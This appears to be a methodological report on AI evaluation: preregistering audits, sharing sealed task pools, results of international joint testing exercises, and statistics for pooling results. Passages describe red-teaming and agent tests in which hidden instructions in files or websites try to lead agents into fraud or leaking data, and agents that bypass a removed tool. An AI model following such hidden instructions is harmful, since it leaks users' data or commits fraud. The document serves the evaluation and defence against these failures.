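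Evals-Consensus, an initiative to build agreement on evaluation practices, has used the Delphi method, in which participants answer questions over several rounds and can revise their answers after seeing the group's responses. The *2026 February "AI Evaluation" Digest* (2026) describes the project as in effect a preregistered protocol, with participants from governance, policy, academia, industry and evaluation practice. By June, the project had published its first guidance after a public consultation. The *2026 June "AI Evaluation" Digest* (2026) says the guidance recommends shared practices for building, documenting, maintaining, using and reporting evaluations. Agreement across these groups makes auditors more likely to adopt the practices, but it is weak evidence that the practices make results comparable, because a Delphi study collects judgements and doesn't have two teams test the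 same system.

### From agreement to release

Once Teams A and B have agreed on a target, they should pilot it, register it, run the tests, log what goes wrong and release the results for each task.

Carro and colleagues have evaluators run the pilot after registration and document any changes it leads to. The Network, which describes preregistration as best practice, has evaluators write, review and approve the planned experiments and a draft of the report before they start setting up the model they will test. Both procedures stop a team from choosing its rules after seeing the scores.

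Two teams should pilot before they register, because a pilot often shows that they have read the same line differently. If they discovered this after registering, each might amend its own copy differently. The teams should run the pilot on an older model and on tasks from outside the sealed pool, so that it doesn't influence their choice of target. Some faults will appear only with Model X, so after registration the teams should begin with a few runs, check that the logs are complete, and agree on any repair.

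The Network suggests using early runs to check that results roughly match the developer's published scores, since a large gap may mean that a provider is serving a damaged version of the model. The two to five tasks in its exploratory set can reveal a broken tool or prompt format but not a moderate loss of performance, because even an undamaged model that solves 80 percent of its tasks will fail at least two out of five about a quarter of the time.

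Both teams then register the same document. Carro and colleagues allow private or public registration, but prefer public where possible because it exposes the plan to feedback. A team that had secretly finished its study couldn't easily make the changes reviewers asked for. If the document has to stay secret, the teams can publish a cryptographic hash, a short code that is computed from the text and changes if anyone alters a word. A hash alone doesn't stop a team from registering five plans and later revealing only the one that worked best, so an outside body should hold a copy of the document and keep a list of everything each team registers.

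The teams shouldn't see each other's scores during the runs. A team that knows the other got 41 percent may look harder for mistakes if its own result is 55 percent than if it is 42. The teams should log every departure from the plan under the agreed rules and report it. Carro and colleagues consider such departures acceptable if the evaluators explain them.

Afterwards, each team releases one row per run, giving the task's code and length group, the outcome, the tokens used and any deviation. The Network also recommends labelling logs as debugging, development or final runs. Without these labels, someone recalculating the success rate could include failed trial runs, or miss that a team had run the final test twice. The task text can stay private while the pool is in use.

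Carro and colleagues answer two common complaints about preregistration. The first is that it takes too much work at the start. They reply that discovering a missing test after collecting data creates more work than discovering it beforehand. The second is that it prevents exploration. They reply that evaluators can still explore and only have to say which analyses they had planned. But they accept that the protocol may be counterproductive for very short projects, purely exploratory work and established routines. SecureBio's four days with Astra would have left little time for all six phases. A specification that auditors had already written would help in such cases, because they would only need to fill in the system and the dates.

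### Can a shared test stay secret?

A test that every team uses is tempting to leak or train on, and one leak would spoil every team's result. But teams can share a target without sharing tasks. Teams A and B can draw separate sets of 200 tasks from the sealed pool, so a leak of Team A's tasks doesn't expose Team B's. AI Evaluation Digest describes a similar game-theoretic argument for private, randomised benchmarks, in which developers who can't predict the tasks have to invest in broad capability instead of preparing for the test.

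Separate draws can also reveal a large leak. If Model X had learned the answers to half of Team A's tasks, Team A would get about 71 percent and Team B about 41 percent. But if only a tenth of Team A's tasks had leaked, Team A would get about 47 percent, and the gap could easily be due to chance.

Giving each team a separate draw of tasks makes their results differ more by chance. Suppose Model X always solves 30 percent of the pool, never solves 48 percent and solves the remaining 22 percent half of the time, for an average of 41 percent. If both teams ran the same 200 tasks, their results would be within 4.6 points of each other in 95 percent of cases. With separate draws of 200, that margin would grow to 9.6 points. Each team would need about 880 tasks to bring it back to 4.6, and the pool doesn't contain enough tasks for two separate draws of that size.

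The teams can recover much of this precision by adding 40 shared tasks and running each one five times. If these tasks have the same mix as the pool, the two rates on them should again agree to within about 4.6 points. Since both teams run the same tasks, a larger gap would mean that the system or the procedure differed. If the shared tasks leak, the teams lose this check but keep their main results.

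Each audit can also expose the tasks, because a hosted model receives their text and its provider could store it even if the auditors never publish it. The teams should either get a written promise that the provider won't keep the tasks or train on them, or retire each task after one use. If they retire the tasks, the pool would last for three audits at 400 tasks per audit.

Near-duplicates weaken the protection further, because a leaked task from one team's draw may reveal the answer to a similar task in the other's. AI Evaluation Digest reports that researchers at DeepMind found 740 near-duplicates in the general-knowledge test MMLU, including 212 exact copies. Whoever builds the pool should remove copies or give similar tasks to the same team.

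Separate private tasks therefore protect well against leaks of particular tasks, but not against training on the whole type of task. If every task in the pool uses one of 20 kinds of flaw, a developer can train a model on those 20 kinds. The model will then improve more on the pool than at finding flaws in general. Only a broader task population would help, but using one would change the target.

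### Old standards and unknown failures

A fixed specification can also become outdated if models come to solve nearly all the tasks, as they did in AISI's suite of short attacks, or if attackers adopt methods that the tasks don't include. The teams can then update the specification and number each version. The Network recommends version numbers for evaluation code, where a change in the first digit marks a significant change of design. For a target, version 1.1 might fix a typing error in the instructions, while version 2.0 might add tasks of up to 40 hours. Auditors should combine results from versions 1.0 and 2.0 in one trend line only if some systems have been tested on both.

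The EU's Code requires general qualities, such as validity, instead of naming tests. These rules stay current longer than named tests would, but each evaluator must still choose a target. Regulators could keep the general rule in the law and let evaluators update a separate specification of the target.

A more serious weakness of uniform audits is that every team may miss the same failure. Suppose any one audit design has a 20 percent chance of revealing a certain fault. Ten teams that share a design still have only about a 20 percent chance of finding it, while ten teams with independent designs have a chance of 1 − 0.8^10, or about 89 percent. Real designs overlap, so the true advantage is smaller, but it is still a good reason not to spend every auditor's whole budget on the common test.

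Part of the remaining budget should go to exploratory red teaming, in which people search freely for ways to make a system fail. Teams don't need a shared target for this because they are looking for examples of failure. If Team A finds a prompt that makes Model X attack a machine outside the test, one confirmed case proves that this can happen, whatever Team B was looking for. Team A has to record the system, the full transcript and how often the prompt worked so that others can check the finding.

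Carro and colleagues argue, by contrast, that even red teamers should aim to estimate risk, from the probability and impact of the problems they find, rather than find as many problems as possible. That is the right aim for a report on how risky a system is, and such a report needs a target, including a population of users or attackers. But it is too much to expect of a first search, when nobody knows yet which failures exist. Once a failure is known, auditors can define a population of similar requests, estimate how often the failure occurs, and add it to the next version of the common test.

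Without a shared target, teams can't compare the number of failures they find. If one team finds twelve and another finds three, the difference may only reflect how long each looked. Finding none is also weak evidence that none exist. If one prompt in 1,000 triggers a failure, a team that tries 500 random prompts has a 61 percent chance of finding no failures.

### Unequal access, secrets and small budgets

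Two teams can share a target only if both have the access it requires. If the developer gives Team A a version without filters and Team B only the public one, the shared target has to use the public version. Team A can test both versions and report the unfiltered result under a separate name. The difference between its two results shows how much the filters matter, which also helps readers interpret Team B's result. Each team should also list the access it asked for and didn't get. *The AI Evaluation Ecosystem* lists AEF-1, an AI Evaluator Forum standard on minimum operating conditions for independent evaluations. Common conditions could make differences in access rarer, but the teams would still have to agree on what to measure.

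In biology, auditors may not be able to show each other their tasks. NTI (2026), a nonprofit that works on nuclear and biological threats, describes an invitation-only working group that compares published evaluation methods. Members cannot attribute remarks to people or organisations, and they keep the discussion high-level, without operational detail. The group plans to contribute to voluntary guidance and reporting conventions. Auditors can use such talks to agree on definitions, but not to establish that two secret sets of tasks are equally hard.

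The teams could check whether their tasks represent the same population by running the same open-weight model on their own tasks, with the same settings, and exchanging only the success rates. If the model solves 40 percent of Team A's 200 tasks and 20 percent of Team B's 200, the 20-point gap is much larger than the nine points or so that chance would explain, so the tasks don't represent the same population. Equal rates would be weaker evidence that they do, because two sets of tasks can be equally hard for one model and still test different skills.

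Cost is a problem mainly for small teams. The Network leaves open whether cheaper versions of an evaluation count as good practice, and which steps a team with little money should prioritize. The specification suggests a partial answer, because some ways to save money change the target and others only widen the margin of error. If Team B can afford only a quarter of the planned work, it should run 50 tasks at the full 10 million tokens rather than 200 tasks at 2.5 million. Its margin of error would double, but it would still be estimating the same success rate as Team A.

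## What did joint tests by government institutes find?

Between November 2024 and July 2025, government institutes held three joint testing exercises through the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, then called the International Network of AI Safety Institutes. They mainly wanted to learn how to test models together, and treated the models' scores as secondary. The models are now old, but the exercises still show where teams with a common plan diverge.

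| | Pilot, November 2024 | Multilingual, February 2025 | Agents: cyber, July 2025 | Agents: leaks and fraud, July 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who ran the main tests | US, UK, Singapore | Singapore | UK, Australia, EU AI Office | Singapore |
| Models | Llama 3.1 405B | Mistral Large, Gemma 2 27B | Two open models, E and F | Closed model A, open model B |
| Tasks | School maths, reading, multilingual questions | Up to 699 prompts in each of ten languages | 119 hacking puzzles | 156 tasks in each of nine languages |
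| Held constant | Model and benchmarks | Prompts, settings, annotation guide | Benchmarks and baseline settings | Tasks, tools, scaffold, annotation guide |
| Differed between teams | Prompts, output limits, answer parsing | Languages annotated | Settings that each institute changed | Languages annotated |

Canada, France, Kenya, Japan and South Korea also took part in the second and third exercises, mostly by translating tasks and analysing or labelling the results.

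### Three teams, one model

In the pilot, all three institutes tested Llama on GSM8K, a set of school maths problems. According to the International Network of AI Safety Institutes' *Improving International Testing of Foundation Models*, each gave the model eight worked examples and asked it to reason step by step. The US got 96.4 percent, the UK 94.8 and Singapore 89.9. The teams then shared their code and logs and read the transcripts together. They traced the differences to token limits and to parsing, the step in which a program extracts the final answer from a reply. After corrections, Singapore's result was 96.2 percent.

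The parsing problem was a scoring error, but the token limit is part of the target, so the teams had to agree on a limit. The published figures don't show how much of Singapore's 6.3-point rise came from resolving the parsing problem and how much came from the token limit.

The institutes deliberately used different prompts on SQuAD2.0, a reading test that includes unanswerable questions. Its F1 score gives partial credit for answers that share words with the correct one.

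| Institute | Worked examples | Step-by-step reasoning | Instructions | F1 score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UK | None | No | Basic | 73.3 |
| Singapore | Four | No | Basic | 77.5 |
| US | None | Yes | Detailed, tuned for this test | 82.7 |

The teams had chosen three different kinds of elicitation, so debugging could not have reconciled these results. The table also can't isolate the effect of any one choice. The US setup differed from the UK's in both reasoning and instructions. Singapore's differed from the UK's in its worked examples and perhaps also in its software, since the exercise used two evaluation platforms.

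Only the US ran the third benchmark, MMMLU, which covers 14 languages. Llama did best in English and much worse in languages such as Yoruba and Swahili. But the worked examples were all in English, so the gap may partly reflect the prompt. After the pilot, the institutes discussed preregistration and common rules for reporting negative results.

### One team, ten languages

In the second exercise, the Network largely avoided such differences by having one institute run each main test. Singapore ran the multilingual prompts, which covered privacy, intellectual property, violent and non-violent crime, and jailbreaks. The UK ran the cyber tests on Mistral Large, with ten attempts at each task. The International Network of AI Safety Institutes' *Improving Methodologies for AI Model Evaluations Across Global Languages* (2025) reports that agreeing on prompts and software beforehand saved time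 in the analysis. But because only one team ran each main test, the exercise couldn't show whether another team would have got the same results.

*Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* (Vij, Chua and colleagues, 2026) gives the full multilingual results, which the Network first published in June 2025. A third model rated whether each reply was acceptable, and people from the institutes then rated the replies in languages they knew. The model's ratings differed from theirs on more than 5 percent of replies in six of the ten languages, and the highest rate was 18.9 percent, in Japanese. The most common disagreement was over replies that opened with a warning but then gave harmful help, which the model rated as acceptable.

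Japan's institute published the counts for 400 Japanese replies from each model.

| | Model 1 | Model 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Unacceptable according to people | 81 | 30 |
| Unacceptable according to both people and the judge | 41 | 11 |
| Unacceptable according to the judge alone | 0 | 0 |

The judge missed about half of the unacceptable replies from Model 1 and almost two thirds of those from Model 2. It also made the models look more alike. Model 1's rate of unacceptable replies was 12.75 points higher than Model 2's by the human labels, but only 7.5 points higher by the judge's.

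The zeros in the last row may be too low. The annotators could see the judge's verdicts and the model's name, which may have made them reluctant to overrule a rejection. Japan's institute suggested hiding this information, and in the third exercise the Network kept the judges' verdicts off the main annotation sheet.

Human labels were not fully reliable either. South Korea's four reviewers often disagreed with each other and sometimes changed their minds on a second reading. Several languages had only one annotator, so differences between languages may partly reflect differences between annotators. In one case, French and English annotators reached opposite verdicts on replies with similar content.

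A faithful translation can also change the task. One Cantonese prompt depended on the copyright in T. S. Eliot's *The Waste Land*, but the annotator worked in Canada, where that copyright expired in 2016. The Malay version of another prompt replaced "forge" with a word meaning "copy", so the request sounded more innocent. To keep the task population the same across languages, the institutes would have had to match each request's meaning and legal setting as well as its words.

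### Which settings mattered in the cyber tests?

The third exercise shifted to testing agents. The European Commission's *AI Office contributes to the third-joint testing exercise* announced it in July 2025, and *International Joint Testing Exercise* (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) gives the full results.

In the cyber strand, the UK, Australia and the EU AI Office used two benchmarks of hacking puzzles: Cybench, with 40 professional-level tasks, and Intercode, with 79 mostly easier ones. The baseline allowed ten attempts per task, with up to 2.5 million tokens per attempt and access to a command line and Python, and the temperature was set to 0.7. Each institute then changed different settings, usually one at a time. The researchers estimated the effects together using a hierarchical model that grouped tasks within benchmarks. They examined the token limit and the number of attempts separately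 in more detail.

| What varied | Values | Finding |
|---|---|---|
| Benchmark | Cybench or Intercode | Largest effect; both models did far worse on Cybench |
| Model | E or F | E tended to do better, with slightly overlapping intervals |
| Prompt | Baseline or two versions with more guidance on reasoning | No significant effect |
| Tools | All, no Python tool or no command-line tools | No significant effect |
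| Temperature | 0.55 to 1.15 | Higher values hurt E but not F |
| Token limit | 2.5 or 5 million | Gains flattened before 1 million |
| Attempts per task | Up to 10 | Uncertainty stopped falling after about five |

Another team could easily read too much into the findings of no significant effect. On Intercode, Model E solved 67.5 percent of tasks with the baseline prompt and 62.0 and 62.8 percent with the two alternatives. Model F fell from 56.5 to 50.8 percent with one of the alternatives. These drops are about half the 11-point gap between the two models with the baseline prompt. Seah and colleagues warn that their intervals are wide, so the exercise doesn't show that teams can choose prompts freely and still compare their results.

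The tool test was mild because the agents could work around a missing tool. When the researchers removed the Python tool, Python itself stayed installed, and the agents learned to run it from the command line. They could also run command-line instructions from inside Python. Without the Python tool, token use on Intercode rose 13-fold for Model E and 120-fold for Model F, so a team with a tight token limit might have seen a larger drop in success.

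The temperature result may not reflect a difference between the models at all. Model F ran with two additional settings that exclude unlikely tokens, and Model E ran with neither restriction. This may be why a higher temperature had so little effect on F. For E, raising the temperature from 0.55 to 1.15 on Intercode increased the number of distinct tool calls by 142 percent and lowered the average score by 39 percent. (The report's closing summary and UK AISI's *International joint testing exercise* name F as the sensitive model, but the detailed analysis consistently names E.)

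The finding about token limits applies only to the models tested. Model E reached its limit in about 81 percent of its failed attempts at Cybench, but doubling the limit hardly helped because the model mostly used the extra tokens to repeat itself. In AISI's later tests, newer models kept improving as the limit rose to 50 million tokens, so auditors can't assume that a limit that was ample in 2025 will be enough for later audits.

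When models attempt each task several times, their success rates can depend heavily on how the attempts are summarized. Model F solved 45 of the 79 Intercode tasks (57 percent) in some attempts but not in others, and Model E did so for 39 (49 percent). Best-of-10 and all-of-10 scoring of the same runs would therefore give success rates 57 percentage points apart for Model F and 49 points apart for Model E.

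Faults in the tests caused some of the agents' failures. The instructions for one Intercode task named a file "encrypt.txt" when it was called "encrypt.py", which directly caused four of ten attempts to fail. A keyword search found signs of faults in the test environment in 40 percent of Model F's failed attempts and 13 percent of Model E's. An automated scan flagged problems with internet access in almost all of the roughly 40 Intercode tasks with low success rates, so some tasks may have seemed hard only because the agent couldn't download what it needed. Comparing teams' results would not expose such faults, because every team that uses the same broken task gets the same wrong result.

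### Leaks, fraud and unassessable runs

The other strand tested whether agents would commit fraud or leak sensitive information. Some tasks were openly malicious. Others were ordinary requests, but either a file or website contained a hidden harmful instruction, or a careless agent could do harm, for example by posting a password. Singapore ran Models A and B once on each task in English, Farsi, French, Hindi, Japanese, Kiswahili, Korean, Mandarin Chinese and Telugu. Models C and D judged the runs, and people independently labelled the same runs.

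Average pass rates were about 46 percent for Model A and 23 percent for Model B, but what counts as a pass depends on the type of task. An agent passes a malicious task by refusing it. To pass an ordinary task, it has to finish the work safely or ask a sensible question, so a technical failure counts against it. A model can also appear safer because it is less capable. Model B scored eight points higher on leakage tasks in Farsi than in English, and Canada's team suspected that the model was worse at following hidden instructions in Farsi. France's team recommended separate pass rates for each type of task.

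Judge C disagreed with people on about 23 percent of runs on average, and Judge D on about 28 percent. The rates ranged from 15 to 36 percent across languages for C and from 23 to 41 percent for D. Both judges were usually more lenient than people, but stricter in Mandarin. Some errors were large enough to change a ranking. On ordinary requests in English, Japan's annotators passed Model A on 68 percent of tasks and Model B on 28 percent, while one judge passed them on 68 and 72 percent.

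The two headline measures also treat unassessable runs differently. Annotators could mark a run "NA" if, for instance, a technical failure made it impossible to tell whether the agent would have behaved safely. Seah and colleagues define the measures as follows:

- Pass rate = runs that people marked "pass" / all runs
- Disagreement rate = runs on which a person and the judge disagreed / runs that people did not mark "NA"

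An unassessable run therefore lowers the pass rate just as an unsafe one does, but is left out of the disagreement rate. The Korean results show the effect on the pass rate. The percentages in South Korea's annex fit the counts below, which suggests that its team excluded unassessable runs from both rates.

| Korean tasks | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| All runs | 156 | 156 |
| Unassessable | 16 | 49 |
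| Passed | 55 | 22 |
| Pass rate over all runs | 35% | 14% |
| Pass rate over assessable runs | 39% | 21% |

Under the common definition, almost a third of Model B's runs count as failures even though they did not get far enough to show how the agent would have behaved. The second rate excludes these runs, but the runs that remain may be the easier ones.

The disagreement rate has the opposite problem, because it leaves out cases that even people found hard. The judges had no "NA" option, so they gave a verdict on every run. If a judge disagreed with people on 20 percent of Model B's 107 assessable Korean runs, the reported rate would be 20 percent. Counting its verdicts on the 49 unassessable runs as disagreements would raise the rate to about 45 percent. Australia's annex may have counted them that way. It gives disagreement rates for Judge C in Mandarin of 34 percent on fraud and 52 percent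 on leakage, while the main text puts the judge's highest overall rate in any language at 36 percent. The annex also attributes the 52 percent figure partly to unassessable runs.

Seah and colleagues note that some annotators forced a pass or fail while others chose "NA" more readily. An institute whose annotators chose "NA" more readily will report lower pass rates, even if the agents behave identically. Since most institutes labelled different languages, this difference in labelling can look like a difference in how safe the agents are in each language.

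### Did the teams themselves add to the spread?

None of the three exercises varied the team separately from the settings, so they can't show how much evaluators add to the spread of results. To measure that, several teams would have to test the same system independently under identical instructions, and analysts would then compare the spread between teams with the spread between one team's repeated runs.

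In the pilot, Singapore's and the US's GSM8K scores ended 0.2 points apart, but only after the two teams had seen each other's scores and debugged their code together. Their agreement is therefore weak evidence of what two independent teams would find. In the multilingual exercise, Japan and Australia reran the Japanese and Mandarin prompts with Singapore's settings in a slightly different inference environment. This is the nearest thing to a replication, but Vij and colleagues give no side-by-side results. Even a clear gap between the results could have come from either the team or the environment.

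In the cyber strand, each institute varied different settings, and the hierarchical model has no term for the institute. If one institute's computers were less reliable, the resulting difference could appear as an effect of the setting that institute varied. South Korea's test in the leakage and fraud strand found no significant effect of temperature between 0 and 1.0, but it used different models and tasks, so it doesn't help separate the effects of institute and setting in the cyber strand.

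The English runs give some indication of how much human scoring adds, because the annexes from Japan and Australia both report human pass rates for them, apparently on the same transcripts.

| English tasks | Number of tasks | Model A: Japan, Australia | Model B: Japan, Australia |
|---|---|---|---|
| Malicious request, fraud | 64 | 58%, 56% | 44%, 44% |
| Malicious request, leakage | 29 | 31%, 34% | 10%, 10% |
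| Hidden instruction, fraud | 13 | 31%, 31% | 15%, 23% |
| Hidden instruction, leakage | 25 | 84%, 84% | 4%, 4% |
| Ordinary request, leakage | 25 | 68%, 72% | 28%, 12% |

In nine of the ten pairs, the totals differ by at most one task, although equal totals can hide disagreements on single tasks that cancel out. The exception is Model B on ordinary requests, which has seven passes in one annex and three in the other. Seah and colleagues don't explain the gap, but Australia's annex attributes the low rate mainly to runs in which the model stopped midway or failed to complete a tool call. The annotators may have differed over how to count such runs, and a written rule for deviations could have settled the question.

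Analysts could properly test the team effect with the existing tasks by having the three institutes in the cyber strand each run the full Intercode baseline and comparing the results. For a task that a model solves with probability *p*, the variance of a single attempt is *p*(1 − *p*). If this variance averages 0.1 over the 79 tasks, which is plausible when about half of them have mixed results, the success rates of two institutes that each make ten attempts per task should be within about three percentage points of each other in 95 percent of cases. A larger gap would suggest a difference in procedure, equipment or the model they were served. Comparing three institutes could reveal such a problem, but three are too few to estimate reliably how much evaluators differ in general.

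## When and how can results be combined?

If three institutes tested the same model on the same baseline, officials would probably want to combine the three results into a single figure. Statisticians call the pooling of separate studies meta-analysis. Its formulas can average any three numbers, so the analyst first has to establish that the average would be meaningful.

When and how results can be combined depends on the targets. The analyst should compare the teams' specifications and identity records before looking at the scores, and then choose one of three ways to proceed.

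| How the targets compare | What to do | Example |
|---|---|---|
| They are the same | Pool the results | Two teams draw different tasks from one sealed pool |
| They differ in a way the analyst can model | Adjust the results, then pool them | One team ran more long tasks than the other |
| They differ in any other way | Report the results side by side | One team measured solo hacking, the other measured uplift for beginners |

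An analyst can adjust for a difference between audits if the teams' logs allow a recalculation, as they often do for the number of attempts, or if someone has tested how the two quantities are related. But no formula predicts what a model would have done without its filters.

### Pooling three results

Suppose Teams E, F and G each estimate how much higher a new model's success rate is than its predecessor's. They share a target, but each team draws its own tasks. A difference of 0.12 means 12 percentage points. The standard error is the typical size of the sampling error.

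| Team | Difference | Standard error | Weight, common-effect | Weight, random-effects |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| E | 0.12 | 0.04 | 38% | 35% |
| F | 0.20 | 0.05 | 24% | 30% |
| G | 0.05 | 0.04 | 38% | 35% |

The common-effect model assumes that there is one true difference and that the results vary only by chance. It gives each result *y* a weight *w* = 1/*s*², where *s* is its standard error, so precise results count for more. With Σ for the sum over all teams:

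- pooled estimate = Σ*wy* / Σ*w*
- standard error of the pooled estimate = 1 / √(Σ*w*)

The weights are 625, 400 and 625. The pooled estimate is 0.113 with a standard error of 0.025, which gives a 95 percent interval from 0.065 to 0.161.

Cochran's Q tests the assumption of one true difference:

Q = Σ*w*(*y* − pooled estimate)²

If the results of *k* teams differ only by chance, Q averages *k* − 1. For the three teams here that average is 2, but Q is 5.54, and chance alone would produce a value at least that large about 6 percent of the time. With so few teams the test often misses real differences, so this result is a warning even though it isn't statistically significant.

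I² is (Q − (*k* − 1)) / Q, or zero if that is negative. It estimates the share of the variation between results that comes from heterogeneity rather than sampling error, which here is about 64 percent. It doesn't measure how large the real differences are. If the teams had got the same three results from four times as many tasks, I² would be 91 percent, although the gaps between the results would be the same.

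The random-effects model assumes that each team has its own true difference, perhaps because of equipment or staff, and that these vary around an average with a standard deviation of τ. The usual DerSimonian-Laird method estimates

τ² = (Q − (*k* − 1)) / (Σ*w* − Σ*w*²/Σ*w*)

and then gives each result a weight of 1/(*s*² + τ²). For the three teams τ is about 0.057, and the pooled estimate is 0.119 with a standard error of 0.041. This figure estimates the average true difference across teams like these three, while 0.113 estimates a single difference that all three share. The standard error is larger because it also covers the luck of which teams took part.

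The usual 95 percent interval, from 0.04 to 0.20, is still too narrow because it treats τ as known. *Transcriptome-informed multi-modal AI for predicting neoadjuvant therapy response from breast cancer biopsies* (2026) pools a prediction tool's accuracy over several groups of patients using the Hartung-Knapp adjustment for small numbers of groups, which changes the interval but not the pooled estimate. For Teams E, F and G, the adjusted interval is −0.06 to 0.30, so their combined results don't establish that the average difference is above zero.

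An official may also want to know what a fourth team would find. A 95 percent prediction interval for that team's true difference is

pooled estimate ± *t* × √(τ² + standard error²)

where *t* comes from a distribution with *k* − 2 degrees of freedom. With three teams *t* is 12.7, and the interval runs from −0.78 to 1.02, although a difference between two success rates can't exceed 1. The problem is that three results reveal very little about τ, which could be anything from zero to about 0.47. Giving each team more tasks would hardly help. With ten teams and the same τ, the interval would run from about −0.02 to 0.26.

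The common-effect model suits studies that closely repeat each other. *Faith in AI can narrow the futures individuals consider* (2026) uses it to pool two experiments that measured the same outcome (a choice between two options) and made the same comparison (an AI predictor against a random one). For Teams E, F and G, finding out why F and G differ by 15 points would be more useful than choosing between 0.113 and 0.119.

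### Audits that share runs, tasks or judges

All these formulas assume that the teams' errors are independent. Suppose instead that Teams E, F and G saved money by sharing one set of runs of the older model. If the older model happened to do badly in those runs, all three differences are too high. When the shared set is as large as each team's own set of runs, the errors have a correlation *ρ* of about 0.5. For *k* equally precise results, the standard error of the average is

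*s* × √((1 + (*k* − 1)*ρ*) / *k*)

With the three teams' actual weights, the same reasoning gives a standard error of 0.035 for the common-effect estimate, instead of 0.025. The three audits contain about as much information as *k* / (1 + (*k* − 1)*ρ*) = 1.5 independent ones. Even if a hundred teams shared those runs, their audits would contain no more information than 1/*ρ* = 2 independent ones. Shared errors also make results agree more closely, so Q and I² will understate the heterogeneity.

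When teams share tasks, the benefit of pooling their results depends on the target. In the earlier example of a sealed pool, Model X solved 41 percent of the tasks on average. Suppose Teams A and B both run the same 200 tasks drawn from that pool. If the target is the success rate on the whole pool, their errors have a correlation of 0.77, because an unusually easy draw raises both results. Treating their errors as independent would give a pooled margin of error of 4.8 points. The correct margin is 6.4 points, only slightly better than one team's 6.8. But if the target is the success rate on those exact 200 tasks, the draw causes no error, and pooling cuts the margin from 3.3 to 2.3 points. *New Report*, NIST's introduction to its 2026 publication on statistical models for evaluation, calls the first target "generalized accuracy" and the second "benchmark accuracy". NIST notes that two models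 can differ significantly in benchmark accuracy but not in generalized accuracy.

Tasks can also be related without being identical, for instance if they come from the same software repository. When Yang and colleagues resampled whole repositories and then pairs of tasks within them, the interval for GPT-4.1's main result widened from 26 to 46 points.

A shared judge or scaffold can cause a bias that averaging doesn't remove. If one judge adds five points to every team's success rate, the pooled rate is also five points too high, and its narrower interval makes that wrong rate look more certain. Analysts should therefore correct for judge error before they pool. The same problem can arise within a single exercise. In the joint test of leaks and fraud, Seah and colleagues used the same two judges in every language, so similar verdicts across languages don't independently confirm each other.

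### Pooling single runs instead of totals

If the teams release the outcome of every run, an analyst can fit one hierarchical model to all of them. A simple version for one system is

log-odds of success = overall level + task effect + team effect

The log-odds of a probability *p* is ln(*p* / (1 − *p*)), which converts the range from 0 to 1 into an unlimited scale. The task effects keep the model from counting two teams' results on the same hard task as independent pieces of evidence. The team effects, which the joint cyber tests' model lacked, capture any remaining differences between teams.

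In *HiBayES*, Luettgau, Coppock and colleagues (2025) present software from AISI for fitting such models. They emphasise partial pooling, which moves every group's estimate towards the overall average, and further if the group has little data. In the random-effects example, a share *s*² / (*s*² + τ²) of each estimate comes from the pooled average and the rest from the team's own result. Team F's 0.20 becomes about 0.165, and Team G's 0.05 becomes about 0.073. Luettgau and colleagues warn that "flat" models, which ignore the groups, tend to overestimate effects and lead to overconfident conclusions.

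*Why Hierarchical Structure Matters for Uncertainty Quantification in Agentic AI Evaluation* compares four ways to calculate uncertainty. The methods that ignored the grouping in the data gave biased estimates, which can make two models seem to differ when they don't. On a benchmark for agents, the hierarchical model's estimate of the effect of reasoning was four times less sensitive to the amount of data than the estimate from resampling whole groups. This stability is useful when each run is expensive, but it doesn't guarantee accuracy. Partial pooling makes estimates more stable by pulling an unusual team's results towards the others, even when the unusual team is right.

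These models also need more assumptions. NIST applied them to 22 language models on three benchmarks and often got narrower intervals than with simple averages, provided the assumptions held. The assumptions matter a great deal when there are few groups. *Autoscoring Anticlimax* (2026), a meta-analysis of AI systems that grade short answers, allows every model, study and training method its own deviation on each question. It had few studies and training methods for such a detailed statistical model, so the researchers refitted the model with Bayesian methods, which add prior assumptions about plausible values, to avoid overconfidence. An analyst with three audit teams would have to do the same, and should show how the result changes under other reasonable priors.

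The main obstacle is a lack of data. *AI Evaluation Should Require Standardized Item-Level Data Releases* (2026) observes that analyses of single test items remain isolated and hard to reproduce because no large, consistent collection of item-level data exists.

### Adjusting for a different mix of tasks

Suppose Team H and Team I test the same system, and in both audits it solves 60 percent of short tasks and 20 percent of long ones.

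| | Short tasks solved | Long tasks solved | Raw success rate | Rate with equal weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Team H | 90 of 150 | 10 of 50 | 50% | 40% |
| Team I | 30 of 50 | 30 of 150 | 30% | 40% |

The 20-point gap comes entirely from the mix of tasks. To remove it, the analyst chooses a common mix in which each type of task has a share *v*, and calculates Σ*vθ*, where *θ* is the success rate on that type. The standard error is √(Σ*v*²*s*²), where *s* is the standard error of each *θ*.

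The order of reweighting and pooling affects the precision. If the analyst reweights each team's result and then pools the two, the margin of error is about 5.0 points. If the analyst first combines the teams' counts for each type of task and then applies the weights, it is about 4.4 points, because this method makes better use of Team H's many short tasks and Team I's many long ones. Neither method works if one type of task is missing from both audits, and a type with only a handful of tasks can make the result very imprecise.

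### Linking different tests

Teams sometimes use different tests that share some tasks. Item response theory, which psychologists developed for exams, puts task difficulty and model ability on one scale. In its simplest form, the log-odds that a model solves a task equal the model's ability minus the task's difficulty.

Suppose one team tests Model X and another tests Model Y, and both tests include the same 40 tasks. X solves 60 percent of the shared tasks and Y solves 50 percent, so X leads by about 0.41 on the log-odds scale. Y also solves 30 percent of a harder set that X was not tested on. If X's log-odds lead is the same on the harder set, and the tasks within each set are about equally difficult, X would solve about 39 percent of the harder set. But with only 40 shared tasks, the 95 percent interval for that prediction runs from about 21 to 61 percent, even if Y's 30 percent is exact.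 With 400 shared tasks, it would run from about 33 to 46 percent.

The method also assumes that, once ability and difficulty are known, success on one task gives no further information about success on another. *Stress-Testing the Reasoning Competence of LLMs With Proofs Under Minimal Formalism* (2026) warns that this assumption can be a problem for some AI benchmarks. Near-copies of a task would violate it, as would a series of tasks that each build on the last.

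Whole benchmarks can also be linked through the models they have in common. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, combined 1,324 scores of 179 models on 38 benchmarks. They assume that

score = σ(*α* × (*C* − *D*))

where *C* is the model's capability, *D* is the benchmark's difficulty, *α* is how steeply scores rise with capability, and σ is an S-shaped curve from 0 to 1. A model whose capability equals the benchmark's difficulty scores 50 percent. The scale has no natural zero, since adding the same amount to every *C* and *D* leaves the predicted scores unchanged, so Ho and colleagues set one benchmark's difficulty to zero. They also dropped models with scores on three benchmarks or fewer, because the method depends on overlap.

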